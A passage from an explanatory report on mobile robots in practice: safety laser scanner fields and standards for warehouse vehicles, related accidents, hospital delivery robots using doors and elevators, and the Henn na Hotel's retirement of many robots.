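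The supplements also differ between scanner models. SICK's *Operating Instructions S300 Mini* (2022) sets a general supplement of 100 mm and a reflector supplement of 200 mm, the latter only for reflectors within 1 m of the field. A company that replaces one scanner model with another should recalculate its fields, even if the vehicle and the building stay the same.

### The person who keeps walking

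The field calculations in both manuals use the vehicle's speed alone. SICK assumes that the person notices the danger and stands still, but for fixed machines it follows a standard based on an approach speed of 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

In the example above, a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s takes 1.8 s to stop, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.9 m. To stop before such a person reached it, the vehicle would need a field of about 4.7 m instead of 1.8 m. Few aisles have room for a field that long, and the vehicle would stop for people who had plenty of time to avoid it. The assumption that people will avoid the vehicle is reasonable for a worker who faces it and knows what it is, but weaker for someone who is carrying a large box or walking backward with a pallet jack.

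### The cost of an extra scan

By default, a SICK scanner must detect an object in two successive scans before it reacts, so that a passing speck of dust doesn't stop the vehicle. In a dirty warehouse, a technician can raise this to as many as 16 scans, but each extra scan lengthens the response time by 30 to 50 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds per scan and 1.5 m/s, each one adds 6 cm to the field. The maximum setting adds 84 cm, which would lengthen the 1.8 m field by almost half.

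SICK's 2021 article says response times and scan settings can change the field length by more than 10 m in some cases. That is hard to reconcile with the manual, because fourteen extra scans at the slowest setting take 0.7 s, and a vehicle would have to travel at about 50 km/h to cover 10 m in that time.

Raising the number of scans to end a run of false stops is dangerous if the technician leaves the protective field unchanged. In *6 common mistakes when setting up safety laser scanners*, Kidman (2019), a safety engineer at SICK, lists wrong scan settings among the errors he keeps seeing. A scanner that causes fewer false stops reduces the temptation to change the setting. In *How AGV protective fields influence productivity*, Kidman (2018) writes that the microScan3 sends about 80,000 pulses per scan, compared with about 500 in conventional scanners, which makes it less sensitive to dust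 and sunlight. SICK sells the microScan3, but the reasoning is sound because averaging many pulses reduces the effect of any single false echo.

### Fields that change with speed

Most robots store several fields and switch between them, because a single field long enough for top speed would prevent the robot from creeping up to a shelf. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection* explains that the robot measures its speed with encoders, which count the turns of its motors, and uses a larger field as it drives faster. The fields also bend in the direction of a turn and grow when the robot carries a load. The robot stops when anything wider than about 70 mm enters the field and stays stopped until the field has been clear for at least two seconds.

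A robot driving at 1.5 m/s covers 0.45 m before it starts to brake. If its scanner is using the 0.35 m field meant for 0.3 m/s, the robot would hit a stationary person at full speed. Kidman warns that this can happen if an ordinary controller or a single switch selects the field. The manual for the S300 Mini requires two independent signal sources, such as two encoders, so that one faulty sensor can't cause a short field to be selected without being detected.

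Switching also takes time. The microScan3 needs 12 milliseconds to process a signal from its own inputs and 28 milliseconds for one that arrives over a network. Its default settings make up for this delay by having the scanner react to an object on the first scan after a switch instead of the second, which saves the length of one scan, at least 30 milliseconds. This isn't always enough. If a vehicle has two linked scanners and one takes its signal through the other, switching takes at least 75 milliseconds, so with a 40-millisecond scan the vehicle has to start switching at least 35 milliseconds early.

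A fully loaded MiR250 gains only about 0.02 m/s in 75 milliseconds, so switching fields late hardly matters when the robot speeds up. A late switch matters more when the robot changes direction, because someone may be standing in the newly active field. SICK recommends overlapping the old and new fields if the timing is uncertain. Some scanners can also monitor several fields at once, which avoids the switch.

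Many vehicles have a warning field in front of the protective field. When an object enters the warning field, the vehicle slows down and so needs a shorter protective field. It can then often pass a person at low speed without stopping.

### What a flat plane misses

The scanner detects only objects that cross its scan plane, which is as thin as the light beam. On vehicles, SICK limits the plane's height to 200 mm so that the scanner can detect people lying on the floor, and considers 150 mm suitable in many cases.

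Feet are the best-known gap in the scanners' protection. MiR warns that its robots may drive over people's feet because the protective fields don't account for them, and it requires everyone in the area to wear safety shoes. It relies on these measures instead of enlarging the fields, although SICK's formula includes a supplement for feet. MiR doesn't explain why, but corridor width is a likely reason. SICK adds the supplement on both sides of the vehicle, so allowing 150 mm for feet would make the field 300 mm wider, and the MiR250 already needs a 1,450 mm corridor in its default configuration.

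A horizontal laser scanner also can't detect a drop, because the drop is below the plane it scans. At the top of a staircase, the light passes over the steps as it would over a level floor. A robot vacuum has cliff sensors to detect drops, but a warehouse robot with only a horizontal scanner needs a barrier or a no-go zone on its map.

Above the scanner's plane, either the surroundings or the robot's own load can cause a collision. The scanner may detect the legs of a table but not the top, which a tall load could hit. A load that sticks out 30 cm beyond the front of the robot leaves 30 cm less room to stop, so it may reach a person's chest even if the robot stops short of their shins. MiR limits the load to the robot's own footprint and asks customers who need more to contact the company. SICK's formula for the field's width uses the loaded vehicle, so an engineer who knows about a wide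 load can allow for it.

A forklift's lowered forks, or the load on them, can block the view of the scanner at that end. The vehicle would then have to stop every time it set down a pallet. Robotics and Automation News' *Sick launches AGV forklift safety solution* describes a system that lets the vehicle continue at 0.3 m/s while the forks block the scanner's view. The low speed compensates for the lost detection but doesn't restore it, so a person behind the load would have to notice the vehicle and move.

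Scanners can also leave gaps in coverage around the vehicle. One scanner at the front can't cover the back, but two at diagonally opposite corners can cover every side. Kidman recalls being asked where to put the scanner on nearly finished machines that already had blind spots in many places.

No arrangement of scanners can cover the far side of a corner. If someone steps out 0.5 m in front of a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s, the vehicle travels 0.45 m before it starts to brake, so it hits the person at almost full speed. To stop within 0.5 m, it would have to approach the corner at about 0.7 m/s. An operator who knows where people step out can set a lower speed there.

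Cameras and 3D scanners could detect tabletops and overhanging loads, but the rules for positioning them are less mature. DGUV's *Fachbereich AKTUELL FBHM-072* explains that ISO 13855, the standard for placing such safeguards, gives clear instructions for light barriers and flat scanners, but that 3D systems need further guidance.

### Fences and shared floors

Warehouses can instead keep people away from the robots, as Amazon used to do by confining its robots to caged-off areas (Mui, 2022, *The Amazon robots are here*). Behind a fence, the distance to the nearest person doesn't limit a robot's speed, and loads can overhang without endangering passers-by. But the fence takes up room, and people and robots can't share the same floor space.

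In June 2022 Amazon announced Proteus, which it calls its first autonomous mobile robot. Amazon said it had historically been difficult to put robots safely in the same space as people. Proteus moves carts of packages and can work outside the fenced areas where, according to Amazon, many of its other robots must still stay.

A fence works regardless of what the robot does. A company that replaces it with a scanner has to rely on the scanner, its settings and the behavior of the people nearby. The company gains flexibility, but somebody has to check the scanner's fields every time the load, the brakes or the layout changes.

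### What the standard for driverless trucks requires

ISO 3691-4, first published in 2020 and now in its 2023 edition, covers driverless industrial trucks, including AMRs. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from a German testing company, explains how the first edition changed the rules for detecting people. The older European standard, EN 1525, required the detection system to generate a signal that allowed the brakes to stop the truck. The ISO standard requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. A maker now has to show that the scanner, controller and brakes work together, and an overhanging load counts as part of the truck.

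Personnel detection and brake control must reach performance level d, the second highest of five reliability levels for safety controls. ISO sets no such level for steering, which is surprising because a robot with a steering fault could leave the path that its protective field covers.

The standard also sorts the floor into zones. A truck may drive at its rated speed if it has more than 500 mm of clearance ahead and on both sides and its personnel detection is active. If the detection is muted (temporarily switched off), the limit in the same space drops to 0.3 m/s and the site needs floor markings or extra warnings. Muting can save considerable space. A MiR250 with a 600 mm wide footprint can pass through a 900 mm corridor with its fields muted. Trucks may go faster where a site restricts access, but Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, points out that this requires a detailed hazard assessment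 and additional protective measures.

Other requirements apply to the truck itself. According to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary from the US standards institute ANSI, the brakes must engage if the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering. The truck must stop if it exceeds its rated speed, and it must hold its load in place even during an emergency stop.

ISO (2023) states in its scope that the condition of the operating zone affects safety. TÜV Rheinland also lists the normal climate conditions, including indoor temperatures from 5 to 40 °C. Together, the zones and climate conditions are closer to a written operational design domain than anything a robot vacuum has. The standard's scope excludes people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path, so a compliant truck can still hit someone who walks around a corner.

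### Injuries and deaths

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022 in severe injury reports that employers sent to the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Stationary robots accounted for 54 of the accidents and mobile robots for 23. The mobile robot accidents caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The researchers call for collision avoidance that can detect individual limbs.

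The pattern is consistent with the gap below the scan plane, but it doesn't prove that scanners missed those feet. The count includes only robots that caused severe injuries, so it can't be used to calculate an injury rate, and the researchers complain that the reports lack detail. Stationary robots were also involved in most deaths. ISHN's *The human-robot interface* cites 41 robot-related deaths in the United States over 26 years, 83% of them involving stationary robots. The other deaths, about seven, occurred when mobile robots were much less common than they are now.

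In 2012, a worker died at a Kraft Foods warehouse in Granite City, Illinois. The worker, who oversaw the automated vehicles, was found pinned between one of them and a metal rack, according to *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher* (2012) in the logistics magazine MHL News. An OSHA spokesman said the agency had not had this type of event before. The magazine blamed a failure to follow safety procedures, but investigators had not yet finished their work.

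The cause of another death is better documented. In December 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator died at a water bottling plant in Washington State that used driverless forklifts to move pallets. Washington FACE, the state's program for investigating workplace deaths, published *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), which shows a strip of plastic torn from pallet wrapping and notes that such strips often obstructed the vehicles' sensors. When a sensor detected an object, the vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the object, according to Safety+Health's *FACEValue*.

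Investigators believe the coordinator tried to pull a piece of plastic from the raised forks without first pressing the emergency stop. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* reports that he was probably bending or kneeling under the forks, outside the sensor's path. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed work and the forks came down on him.

The sensor correctly detected that the obstacle had left its field, but the coordinator was beside the field, doing what the alarm required. The investigators recommended that employers put the manufacturer's safety requirements into their written procedures and train workers. A restart button would protect workers better, provided the company placed it where nobody could reach it from under the forks. Automatic restart saves a worker from walking to the vehicle after every false stop, but that benefit doesn't apply when a worker has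 to clear an obstruction anyway.

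## Fixed routes, elevators and ward routines of hospital delivery robots

A hospital can't train its patients and visitors to move around robots the way a warehouse can train everyone who works near them. Hospital robots have sensors that stop them in front of people. The TUG, from the Pittsburgh company Aethon, is a low motorized unit that pulls a cart or carries a locked cabinet. KFF Health News' *R2D2's Next Assignment* reports that when a visitor to a San Francisco hospital stepped into a TUG's path, it stopped about 2 feet (60 cm) away. To complete a delivery, the robot also needs a mapped route, doors and elevators that respond to it, and somebody to unload it.

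### Loading and the mapped route

At Mercy Hospital Jefferson in Missouri, a pharmacist fills a TUG robot's drawers and assigns a stop to each one. The recipient needs a unique ID and a fingerprint to open the drawer, according to Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* (2023). To prepare for this kind of check, UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco put the fingerprints of 3,000 employees and 500 physicians on file, as CIO's *At UCSF Medical Center, robot-aided healthcare is here* reports. Some hospitals also restrict the cargo. Dartmouth Health doesn't let its TUGs carry controlled substances, such as opioids.

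Before the TUGs make their first delivery, a small robot maps the hallways they will use, according to HEC Media's *High-Tech TUG Robots at Mercy Hospital St. Louis Help Nurses*. *Robotic ordering and delivery system software and methods*, an Aethon patent (Zini, Allen and colleagues, 2017), describes a stored floor plan with intended paths between locations. The robot uses its sensors to stay close to the path and avoid obstacles. A TUG goes only where somebody has planned a path, unlike a robot vacuum, which may go anywhere its owner hasn't excluded.

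The building has to suit the robots' fixed routes. Aethon's *Mobile robots in hospital design projects* lists requirements for architects on corridor widths, door hardware, ramps, elevators, passing zones and parking. When UNC Hospitals in North Carolina began expanding from 2 TUG robots to 18 in 2018, it routed them mainly through back hallways. In *The TUG Robots Are Coming* (2018), UNC Health Care asks employees to clear objects out of the robots' way and never to leave a cart or stretcher in the areas reserved for the robots.

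Robots on a mapped route can still hit things or block each other. A nurse at the San Francisco hospital told KFF Health News that TUGs had run into computers, glass doors and one another. Sometimes two got stuck near the nurses' station, each waiting for the other to pass, which endangered nobody but stopped both deliveries. The hospital had spent about $6 million on its 27 robots, including changes to the building, or roughly $220,000 each.

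### Doors

A TUG has no arm, so it can't push a door open. Aethon explains that the robot signals a door controller over Wi-Fi, and the controller activates a powered opener. The hospital therefore needs an opener and a controller at every closed door on the route.

*Lift and Doors Integration*, the technical documentation for a robot system in a library, describes controllers that each connect to a door's motor, motion sensor and card-access system. After an "open" command, the door stays open until another command closes it. If the controller goes offline, it ignores all requests until the connection returns. A door might therefore stay open behind the robot if the connection failed before the "close" command arrived. That would matter more at a pharmacy than at a library, so a hospital would want secure doors to close by themselves after a set time.

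### How a robot uses an elevator

Aethon's robots call elevators over Wi-Fi instead of pressing buttons. According to Aethon's *ReadyElevator* (2026), the elevator's service company wires an interface box to the elevator controller, and the robots send their requests to this box. One box can coordinate several elevators so that robots don't compete for the same car.

According to the library's documentation, the robot software sends a request every second, and a server passes it to a small industrial computer wired to the elevator. The elevator first takes everyone already on board to their floors. It then cancels calls from people waiting on the landings, switches to a robot mode, and shows a message about the mode on its displays. In this mode, pressing a button has no effect.

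The elevator reports its state every second or two, so the robot software can confirm that the car has arrived before the robot moves. The doors stay open while the robot boards and close when the software sends the destination floor. They open again there and stay open. The elevator returns to normal use once the robot has finished using it.

The library's engineers also planned for failures:

| Problem | What the elevator does | How robot service resumes |
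|---|---|---|
| Server loses contact with the elevator's control box | Returns to normal use | Automatically, when contact returns |
| Fire alarm | Goes to the first floor and keeps its doors open | Someone restarts the control box |
| Elevator can't enter robot mode within 10 minutes | Returns to normal use | Someone restarts the control box |
| Elevator doesn't reach the floor within 2 minutes | Returns to normal use | Someone restarts the control box |

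In each case the elevator stops serving the robot and gives people priority. This makes sense for the building, but it can strand the robot. If the connection fails while a robot is inside the elevator, the next passenger may find it there. The documentation has no procedure for getting the robot out, so in a hospital somebody would have to fetch it.

Hospitals need a fire alarm plan for the robots as well as for the elevator. At Stanford Hospital, TUGs pull over to the side of the hallway when an alarm goes off, according to Health Facilities Management's *Robots assist Stanford Hospital’s environmental services team*. UNC Health Care treats its TUGs as carts under the fire code and tells staff to move them out of exit routes. Staff would need to do this even with robots that pull over by themselves, because a robot with a flat battery can't move itself.

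The elevator maker Otis can also tell robots when an elevator enters fire service or a medical team takes it over. An Otis director interviewed in *Otis shares the secrets to controlling elevators for robots* (Oitzman, 2025) said the company encourages robot makers to program a response to these signals. Some may not, so a hospital should check what its own robots do. Otis's system runs in the cloud, so an internet outage could cut robots off from its elevators. Aethon's system runs on the hospital's own network, so its robots could still call elevators during an outage as long as that network worked.

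### Sharing the elevator with people

UNC Health Care tells staff not to ride in an elevator with a TUG robot, because the robot has to maneuver inside. People therefore can't use an elevator while a robot is riding in it, and hospitals have to decide whether people or robots get priority.

Odense University Hospital in Denmark gives priority to people. Its two robots wait in front of the elevator until nobody has used it for 15 seconds, according to Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, a doctoral thesis from Aalborg University. This rule works well in quiet periods but can cause long waits in busy ones. If people restart the 15-second count at random, once every m seconds on average, the robot's average wait is

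wait = m(e^(15/m) − 1)

The robot waits about 26 seconds when restarts come every 15 seconds on average, and about 95 seconds when they come every 5 seconds on average. Tripling the traffic therefore makes the wait almost four times as long.

When a robot at Odense is using the elevator, people must wait or squeeze in beside it. It parks in the middle of the car, which leaves no room for a trolley. One laboratory technologist complained that the robot sometimes takes so long to turn around that the doors close before it gets out.

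At a hospital in Aabenraa, also in Denmark, eight robots shared the elevators with staff. Porters often pressed the robots' emergency stop buttons, which the makers had provided to prevent injuries, so that they could use the elevators first.

### Where the delivery ends

Someone has to meet a TUG when it arrives at a ward. At Mercy Jefferson, the robot waits up to 10 minutes at each stop before moving on, so a nurse who is busy for longer misses the delivery. It returns to the pharmacy after its last stop, and a run can last more than an hour. A nurse at an early TUG hospital felt hurried by the robot. "It gets on my nerves because I'm not fast enough," she said in WRAL's *Nurses Get Robotic Assistance At Moore County Hospital*.

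At Scripps Memorial Hospital La Jolla in California, ten TUG robots carry meals from the kitchen and ride the elevators while staff monitor them on iPads. Employees meet each cart in the elevator lobby and take the trays to the patients, so the robots do not go to patients' rooms, according to Scripps Health's *Robotic Carts Help Scripps Hospital Deliver Meals*.

This arrangement gives the robot the hauling, which is the part of the job that suits it best. The kitchen was more than two football fields from the elevators, one hallway sloped, and a loaded cart could weigh 300 pounds (136 kg). Some employees walked up to 13 miles a day. The robot takes over most of that walking, and it doesn't have to find the right bed or detect that a patient has stopped eating. But the hospital must have someone in the lobby when the cart arrives, or the food gets cold.

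### One robot on two kinds of ward

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied how staff at one hospital worked with a delivery robot. Post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made it part of their routine, while medical units resisted it. The researchers attributed the difference to the medical units' low tolerance for interruptions, their view that the robot created more work than it saved, and the traffic and clutter in its path.

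Loading and unloading mattered too. Boinot reports in *A robot as a co-worker?* that on the post-natal unit, a support worker who didn't have to transport patients was always there to load linen onto the robot. Staff there also had fewer emergencies and less need to multitask. One of them called the robot "my buddy", whereas people on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying, according to *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a summary of a New Scientist report.

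Both kinds of ward used the same robot, so its technical abilities alone can't explain the difference. Clutter made navigation harder on the medical units, but better navigation wouldn't have stopped the robot from interrupting a nurse at a bad moment. Stanford's TUGs, for example, make fixed announcements and don't respond to speech, so a nurse can't ask one to come back later.

### Three Danish hospitals

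Kristina Tornbjerg Eriksen followed robots at three Danish hospitals for an Aalborg thesis. The first was in Sønderborg, where two robots pulled carts of dishes through the basement. They didn't fit in the elevators with a cart attached, so they couldn't leave that floor. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) describes the Sønderborg study, which included interviews with 26 employees, 16 of them from the kitchen.

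The hospital had marked lanes for the robots at corridor junctions, but the robots left them to avoid people, trucks and objects on the floor. If a robot couldn't get around an obstacle, it stopped and waited until the way was clear. Eight of the 16 kitchen workers did some of the robots' work themselves because they couldn't rely on them. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The porters gained nothing from the robots but had to slow their own trucks behind them in the narrow corridors.

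A manager told Tornbjerg Eriksen that one cart delivery took 7 steps, but she counted 28 when she followed a robot on the same task. Many of the extra steps were encounters with people. In one, a health worker stepped in front of the robot, which stopped for five minutes and blocked a kitchen worker bringing hot meals to patients. The robot's safety function had worked correctly, but the corridor was too narrow for anyone to pass.

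In Aabenraa, the robots' software allowed only one robot into a zone at a time. This was meant to prevent a "Tug of war", but it made the robots stand still while they waited for each other. Employees often mistook the wait for a fault and called the technician, who said the robots usually started again within 10 minutes. A message on the robot explaining the wait might have prevented many of these calls. There is less evidence from Aabenraa than from Sønderborg because most of the Aabenraa robots were in their docks during building work.

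The robots at Odense, which carried blood samples for laboratory technologists, did much better. Tornbjerg Eriksen interviewed 20 of the technologists. *Understanding human-robot teamwork in the wild* (Eriksen and Bodenhagen, 2023) attributes the success to suitable surroundings and a clear division of responsibility. The robots used wide corridors, and the hospital kept them out of its crowded basement after tests there failed. One technical manager was responsible for them, monitored them by phone and tried to start work on any fault within five minutes.

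This comparison can't establish which factor mattered most. The Odense robots also carried lighter cargo than the Sønderborg robots, which pulled large carts. If a hospital hired a robot manager but kept its narrow corridors, its porters might still be angry.

The robots in Odense couldn't detect objects below a certain height, and Tornbjerg Eriksen watched one push a hand-sanitizer stand along the corridor. A mail worker reported that a robot had knocked over her parked scooter and scattered the letters. When the manager heard about this, he changed the robot's permitted zones to keep it away from the walls there. Staff were soon moving a low handcart out of its way. The sensors stayed the same, so a low object left anywhere else on the route could still cause a collision.

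### Moxi and the evidence on time saved

Moxi, from the Texas company Diligent Robotics, is about 4½ feet (1.4 m) tall, weighs about 300 pounds and has a bendable arm. An arm could in principle press elevator buttons, so the hospital wouldn't need to wire its elevators for the robot. Aethon's *Solutions for Hospitality* calls button pushing unreliable. Aethon sells the wired alternative, but its objection is plausible because people waiting for an elevator often stand in front of the buttons.

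Moxi has an arm but still needs the same arrangements as a TUG. At MacNeal Hospital near Chicago, staff summon two Moxis from kiosks, the robots follow programmed routes, and employees open the drawers with their ID badges. The Catholic Health Association reports that supplies usually arrive within 10 minutes of a request. It also reports that the number of hospitals using Moxi grew from 2 to 14 during 2022 and that the robots made 160,000 deliveries that year.

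Evidence that these robots save time is weaker than the delivery counts suggest. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026) summarizes the main pilots, including a 2011 study of TUGs in a hospital pharmacy. The pharmacy shortened both the time from checking a medicine to delivering it and the time from receiving an order to printing its label. A delivery robot can't print labels, so some of the gain must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from staff no longer having to leave the pharmacy to make deliveries.

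A Moxi pilot found that medicine delivery was four times as fast with the robot as before, but the earlier speed was based on staff anecdotes. In another pilot, average deliveries grew significantly over four weeks at one of the three sites. Neither result measures how much more time nurses spent with patients.

Some usage figures are doubtful too. KFF Health News reports that the San Francisco hospital's 27 TUGs each travel about 35 miles a day and together make 157,000 trips a year. That is about 16 trips per robot per day, at more than 2 miles per trip. But UCSF's *Higher Tech and Higher Touch* (2015) describes the building as almost three football fields long, so an average trip would cover about 13 times the building's length. Either the trips included many stops or one of the figures is wrong.

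### What nurses' work leaves room for

For the 2026 study, an engineer also spent 53 hours watching nursing staff in the emergency department, intensive care, surgical recovery and a general ward of a large New England hospital. The researchers identified 78 barriers to using robots and other technology and grouped them into 20 themes. They concluded that current robots are best suited to background work away from the bedside.

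Every unit had clutter and cramped spaces. In one, an assistant left a full trash bag in a doorway. The Wi-Fi didn't reach the corners of the emergency department, so a robot there might be unable to open a door. Nurses switched tasks quickly and were often interrupted, so a robot that needed unloading at a fixed time would compete with patients for the nurses' attention.

The observer found few robots in use, so many of the barriers in the study are predictions based on how nurses work with other equipment. All the observations took place during the day, but Mercy Jefferson also runs its pharmacy robots at night, when corridors are probably emptier.

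One incident in the emergency department suggests that staff would not reliably follow rules about keeping a robot's path clear. The department had spent $23,000 tethering its equipment cables so that nurses couldn't take them. After about two weeks, staff had cut many of the tethers with surgical shears. A nurse educator explained that nurses put their own patient first, even when this made things harder for other nurses. A nurse who urgently needed somewhere to leave a stretcher would probably use the robot's parking space.

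## Why Henn na Hotel retired half its robots

A hospital delivery robot does one job, with employees to load it and meet it at its destination. In July 2015, the Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, southern Japan, tried to give robots most of its jobs at once. The hotel, whose name can mean "strange" or "changing", is part of the Huis Ten Bosch theme park. According to *Robots to run Japanese hotel* (Melwani, 2015), the company expected robots to staff the front desk, carry luggage and clean rooms.

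Fortune (2015) reported that the owner, Hideo Sawada, said the robots were there for efficiency, not as a gimmick. Gizmodo's *Robots Ruin Robot Hotel* reports that he wanted robots to make up 90% of the staff. The hotel was in a rural area badly short of workers. The Wall Street Journal's *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots* (2019), the fullest account of what followed, reports that the hotel also hoped to attract foreign tourists.

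The hotel opened with about 80 robots and later had 243, many of them for entertainment. By January 2019, it had retired more than half.

In *Are these the first robot redundancies?*, Harrington reports a company spokesman's statement that every room had contained a robot assistant called Churi, and that removing it had greatly reduced the total number of robots. The hotel had more than 100 rooms, and half of its 243 robots is about 122, so Churi probably accounts for most of the cut. The other retirements hardly changed the count, but they show more about where robots can work.

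### The limit each robot met

Two robots carried luggage to guests' rooms, but they could reach only about two dozen of them. They needed flat surfaces, and the route to the annex buildings ran outdoors, where they failed in rain or snow, according to Hotel Management Network. *Service robots in the hospitality industry* (Reis, Melão and colleagues, 2020) describes a porter robot that worked only in building A, although there were also rooms in buildings B and C. An elevator link like a hospital's might have let it reach another floor, but it still couldn't have crossed a wet path. A guest in 2017 found the porters slow and noisy and said they got stuck trying to pass each other, a problem the hospital robots in San Francisco also had.

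Churi was a doll with a tulip-shaped head that adjusted the lights and heating by voice command. It woke one guest, Yoshihisa Ishikawa, every few hours by asking him to repeat his request. At 6 a.m. he realized it was reacting to his snoring. Like the woman in Changwon with her robot vacuum, he wasn't sure how to turn it off.

A voice assistant has to determine whether a sound is speech and whether the speaker is addressing it. Churi mistook Ishikawa's snoring for speech. It apparently also mistook conversation between guests for requests, because another guest complained that it spoke while people in the room were talking to each other. Asking someone to repeat a request is reasonable during a conversation, but doing so beside a sleeping guest caused the problem. The hotel could have kept Churi silent at night, provided the room had an ordinary light switch.

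Churi also had trouble with foreign guests. Makery's *I spent a night at the robot hotel in Nagasaki* (2016) reports that it took several tries in English to get Churi to turn off the lights. When the guest asked for a song and added "please", Churi interpreted this as a request to switch to Japanese.

Two robot velociraptors stood at the check-in desk. Reis and colleagues explain that the reception robots had no speech recognition and reacted when a guest pressed a button. Guests typed their details into a touch screen, so check-in was in effect self-service. The robots couldn't copy foreign guests' passports. In the NPR interview *This Time Humans Triumph Over Robots As They Take Back Hotel Jobs* (WFAE, 2019), the Journal's reporter Alastair Gale describes an employee coming out from behind a curtain to do it.

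The main concierge robot couldn't answer ordinary questions about flight schedules or sights in nearby cities. It could answer only a certain list of questions, which guests couldn't see. The hotel did try to state a limit, with a recorded voice at the front desk that warned guests not to ask a difficult question "because I am a robot". But guests couldn't tell which questions counted as difficult. A question about flight times, for example, would seem easy to anyone who could look them up on a phone.

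The lobby also had a troupe of dancing human and dog robots. A guest who visited in mid-2016 recalled that about half of the puppy-sized dancers seemed broken or in need of charging.

### How the robots added work

A robot that does part of a job leaves the rest to the staff, and the rest can take longer than the whole job did before. Suppose a task takes an employee h minutes and the robot completes a share p of these tasks alone. Each failure costs the employee e extra minutes, for example to walk over and deal with an annoyed guest, and charging and repairs add m minutes per task. The staff time per task is then

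T = (1 − p)(h + e) + m

The robot saves labor only if staff spend less time per question with it than without it. In a made-up example, staff take 2 minutes to answer a question by phone, and 5 minutes more if the robot has already failed to answer it. The robot would have to answer about 71% of questions for staff to break even, not counting time spent on charging and repairs. If it answered 60%, staff would spend an average of 2.8 minutes per question, 40% more than without the robot. A robot that usually works can therefore still add to the staff's workload.

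The staff knew in advance which rooms the luggage robots couldn't reach, so those trips added little work. But if guests were spread evenly over the rooms, the robots could do at most about a quarter of the carrying, and any time staff spent freeing two stuck robots would reduce the time saved. The dancing robots replaced no human task, so h was zero and every minute of charging was added work, which they could justify only by attracting guests.

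Staff also have to be available for exceptions. Someone had to be behind the curtain whenever a foreign guest might arrive, even if most guests that day were Japanese. The hotel could therefore save minutes at the desk but could not reduce the number of staff on shift.

Gale says the hotel's seven employees spent most of their time recharging robots or helping guests when the robots failed. At the peak, the hotel had about 35 robots per employee. The general manager, Takeyoshi Oe, increased overtime to cope. After the hotel retired half its robots, an employee who had worked there for three years said the work was easier because guests called less often for help with robots.

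Other accounts treat the same number of employees as a success. Raconteur quotes Nick Naumov, a tourism lecturer, who says the hotel started with 30 staff for 140 rooms and cut them to seven when things went well. Reis and colleagues also cite seven employees, but for a 98-room hotel, and compare that with at least 30 at a conventional one. They credit the mix of people and robots that followed the cut. Going from 30 employees to seven is a 77% reduction, but that figure overstates the saving if the seven could manage only by working overtime.

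The lack of room telephones made the failures worse. The rooms had no phone because Churi was supposed to handle guests' requests (Mander, *Robot hotel fires bots as they create more work for humans*). In 2017 a guest named Atsushi Nishiguchi gave up on Churi after an angry exchange, looked for a phone to call reception, and had to dial the hotel's main number on his own cellphone. A foreign visitor without phone service would have had to walk to the lobby. An ordinary telephone would have cost little and kept Churi's mistakes minor.

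### Why the luggage arm worked

The hotel kept a large mechanical arm that moved luggage into and out of storage boxes near the entrance. The arm stays in one place and guests bring their bags to it, so stairs, rain and other robots can't stop it. It puts every bag in a box, so it handles much the same shape each time, and it doesn't have to understand speech. Yotel, another hotel chain, uses similar arms, according to Engadget's *Japan's robot hotel 'fires' over half its robotic workers*.

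The luggage arm seems to have succeeded because the hotel had fixed nearly everything about its task in advance. Any remaining problem, such as a bag too big for the box, comes up at the counter, where the guest can ask an employee to look after the bag. Being out of sight doesn't explain the arm's success, because although the spokesman described luggage sorting as a back-of-house task, Gale names the arm as one of the first things a visitor sees.

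Reports differ on whether the hotel retired its dinosaur robots. Hotel Management Network lists them among those retired, and Best Practice AI says the company withdrew the front-desk robots at its properties. Gale, who spent a night at the hotel, says the velociraptors stayed. His account is more reliable, and keeping them makes sense because they are the robots people come to see.

### What the managers said

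Oe said the trouble began when the hotel added more robots after a good start. He had considered upgrades but had to weigh them against the cost of replacing machines often. Churi had been in service for four years. Oe told The Wall Street Journal that this was a long time for such a device, since people often replace their phones after about two. Sawada said of Churi, "She got a bad reputation." He hadn't given up on a hotel without human staff, but accepted that many jobs currently suited only people.

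Obsolescence is a good explanation for why the hotel retired Churi, because guests compared it with Siri and Alexa, which kept improving. It doesn't explain the luggage carriers' trouble with rain or the check-in robots' trouble with foreign guests' passports. Rain and foreign guests were as predictable in 2015 as in 2019, and the hotel was trying to attract foreign guests.

Some of Henn na Hotel's robots failed even at simple tasks. The porters failed at carrying suitcases because the route was difficult, and the dinosaur robots could not copy passports. *ロボットホテルの可能性と課題* (Kodama, 2019), a Japanese study of robot hotels, is therefore only partly right to suggest that there would have been no problem if the hotel had given its robots only simple tasks.

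The chain was not in financial trouble. Mander reports that in the year to October 2017, sales in the hotel business of H.I.S., Sawada's travel company, rose 24% to 8.2 billion yen and operating profit rose 38%. The robots may well have paid for themselves as an attraction while failing to save labor. Reis and colleagues mention media reports of guests staying an extra night to experience the robots.

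### Fewer jobs for robots in the newer hotels

The chain had begun to expand before it retired half its robots. PTS, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reported in March 2017 that the chain's second hotel had 140 machines of nine types, with human staff to maintain them. The hotels that opened in 2019 gave their robots narrower jobs. MCPC, a Japanese mobile computing consortium, describes a branch in Osaka where a small humanoid called RoBoHoN stands at the front desk. Guests choose one of four languages and pick a topic from a menu on a tablet, and the robot reads out the information. The menu shows guests exactly what the robot can answer, which the concierge in Sasebo did not do.

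Room assistants returned as well. In March 2019, two months after the news about Churi, another Osaka branch opened with a RoBoHoN in each of the 15 rooms on one floor. Each robot could answer questions about the hotel, such as the checkout time and Wi-Fi password, and could also sing, dance and read stories.

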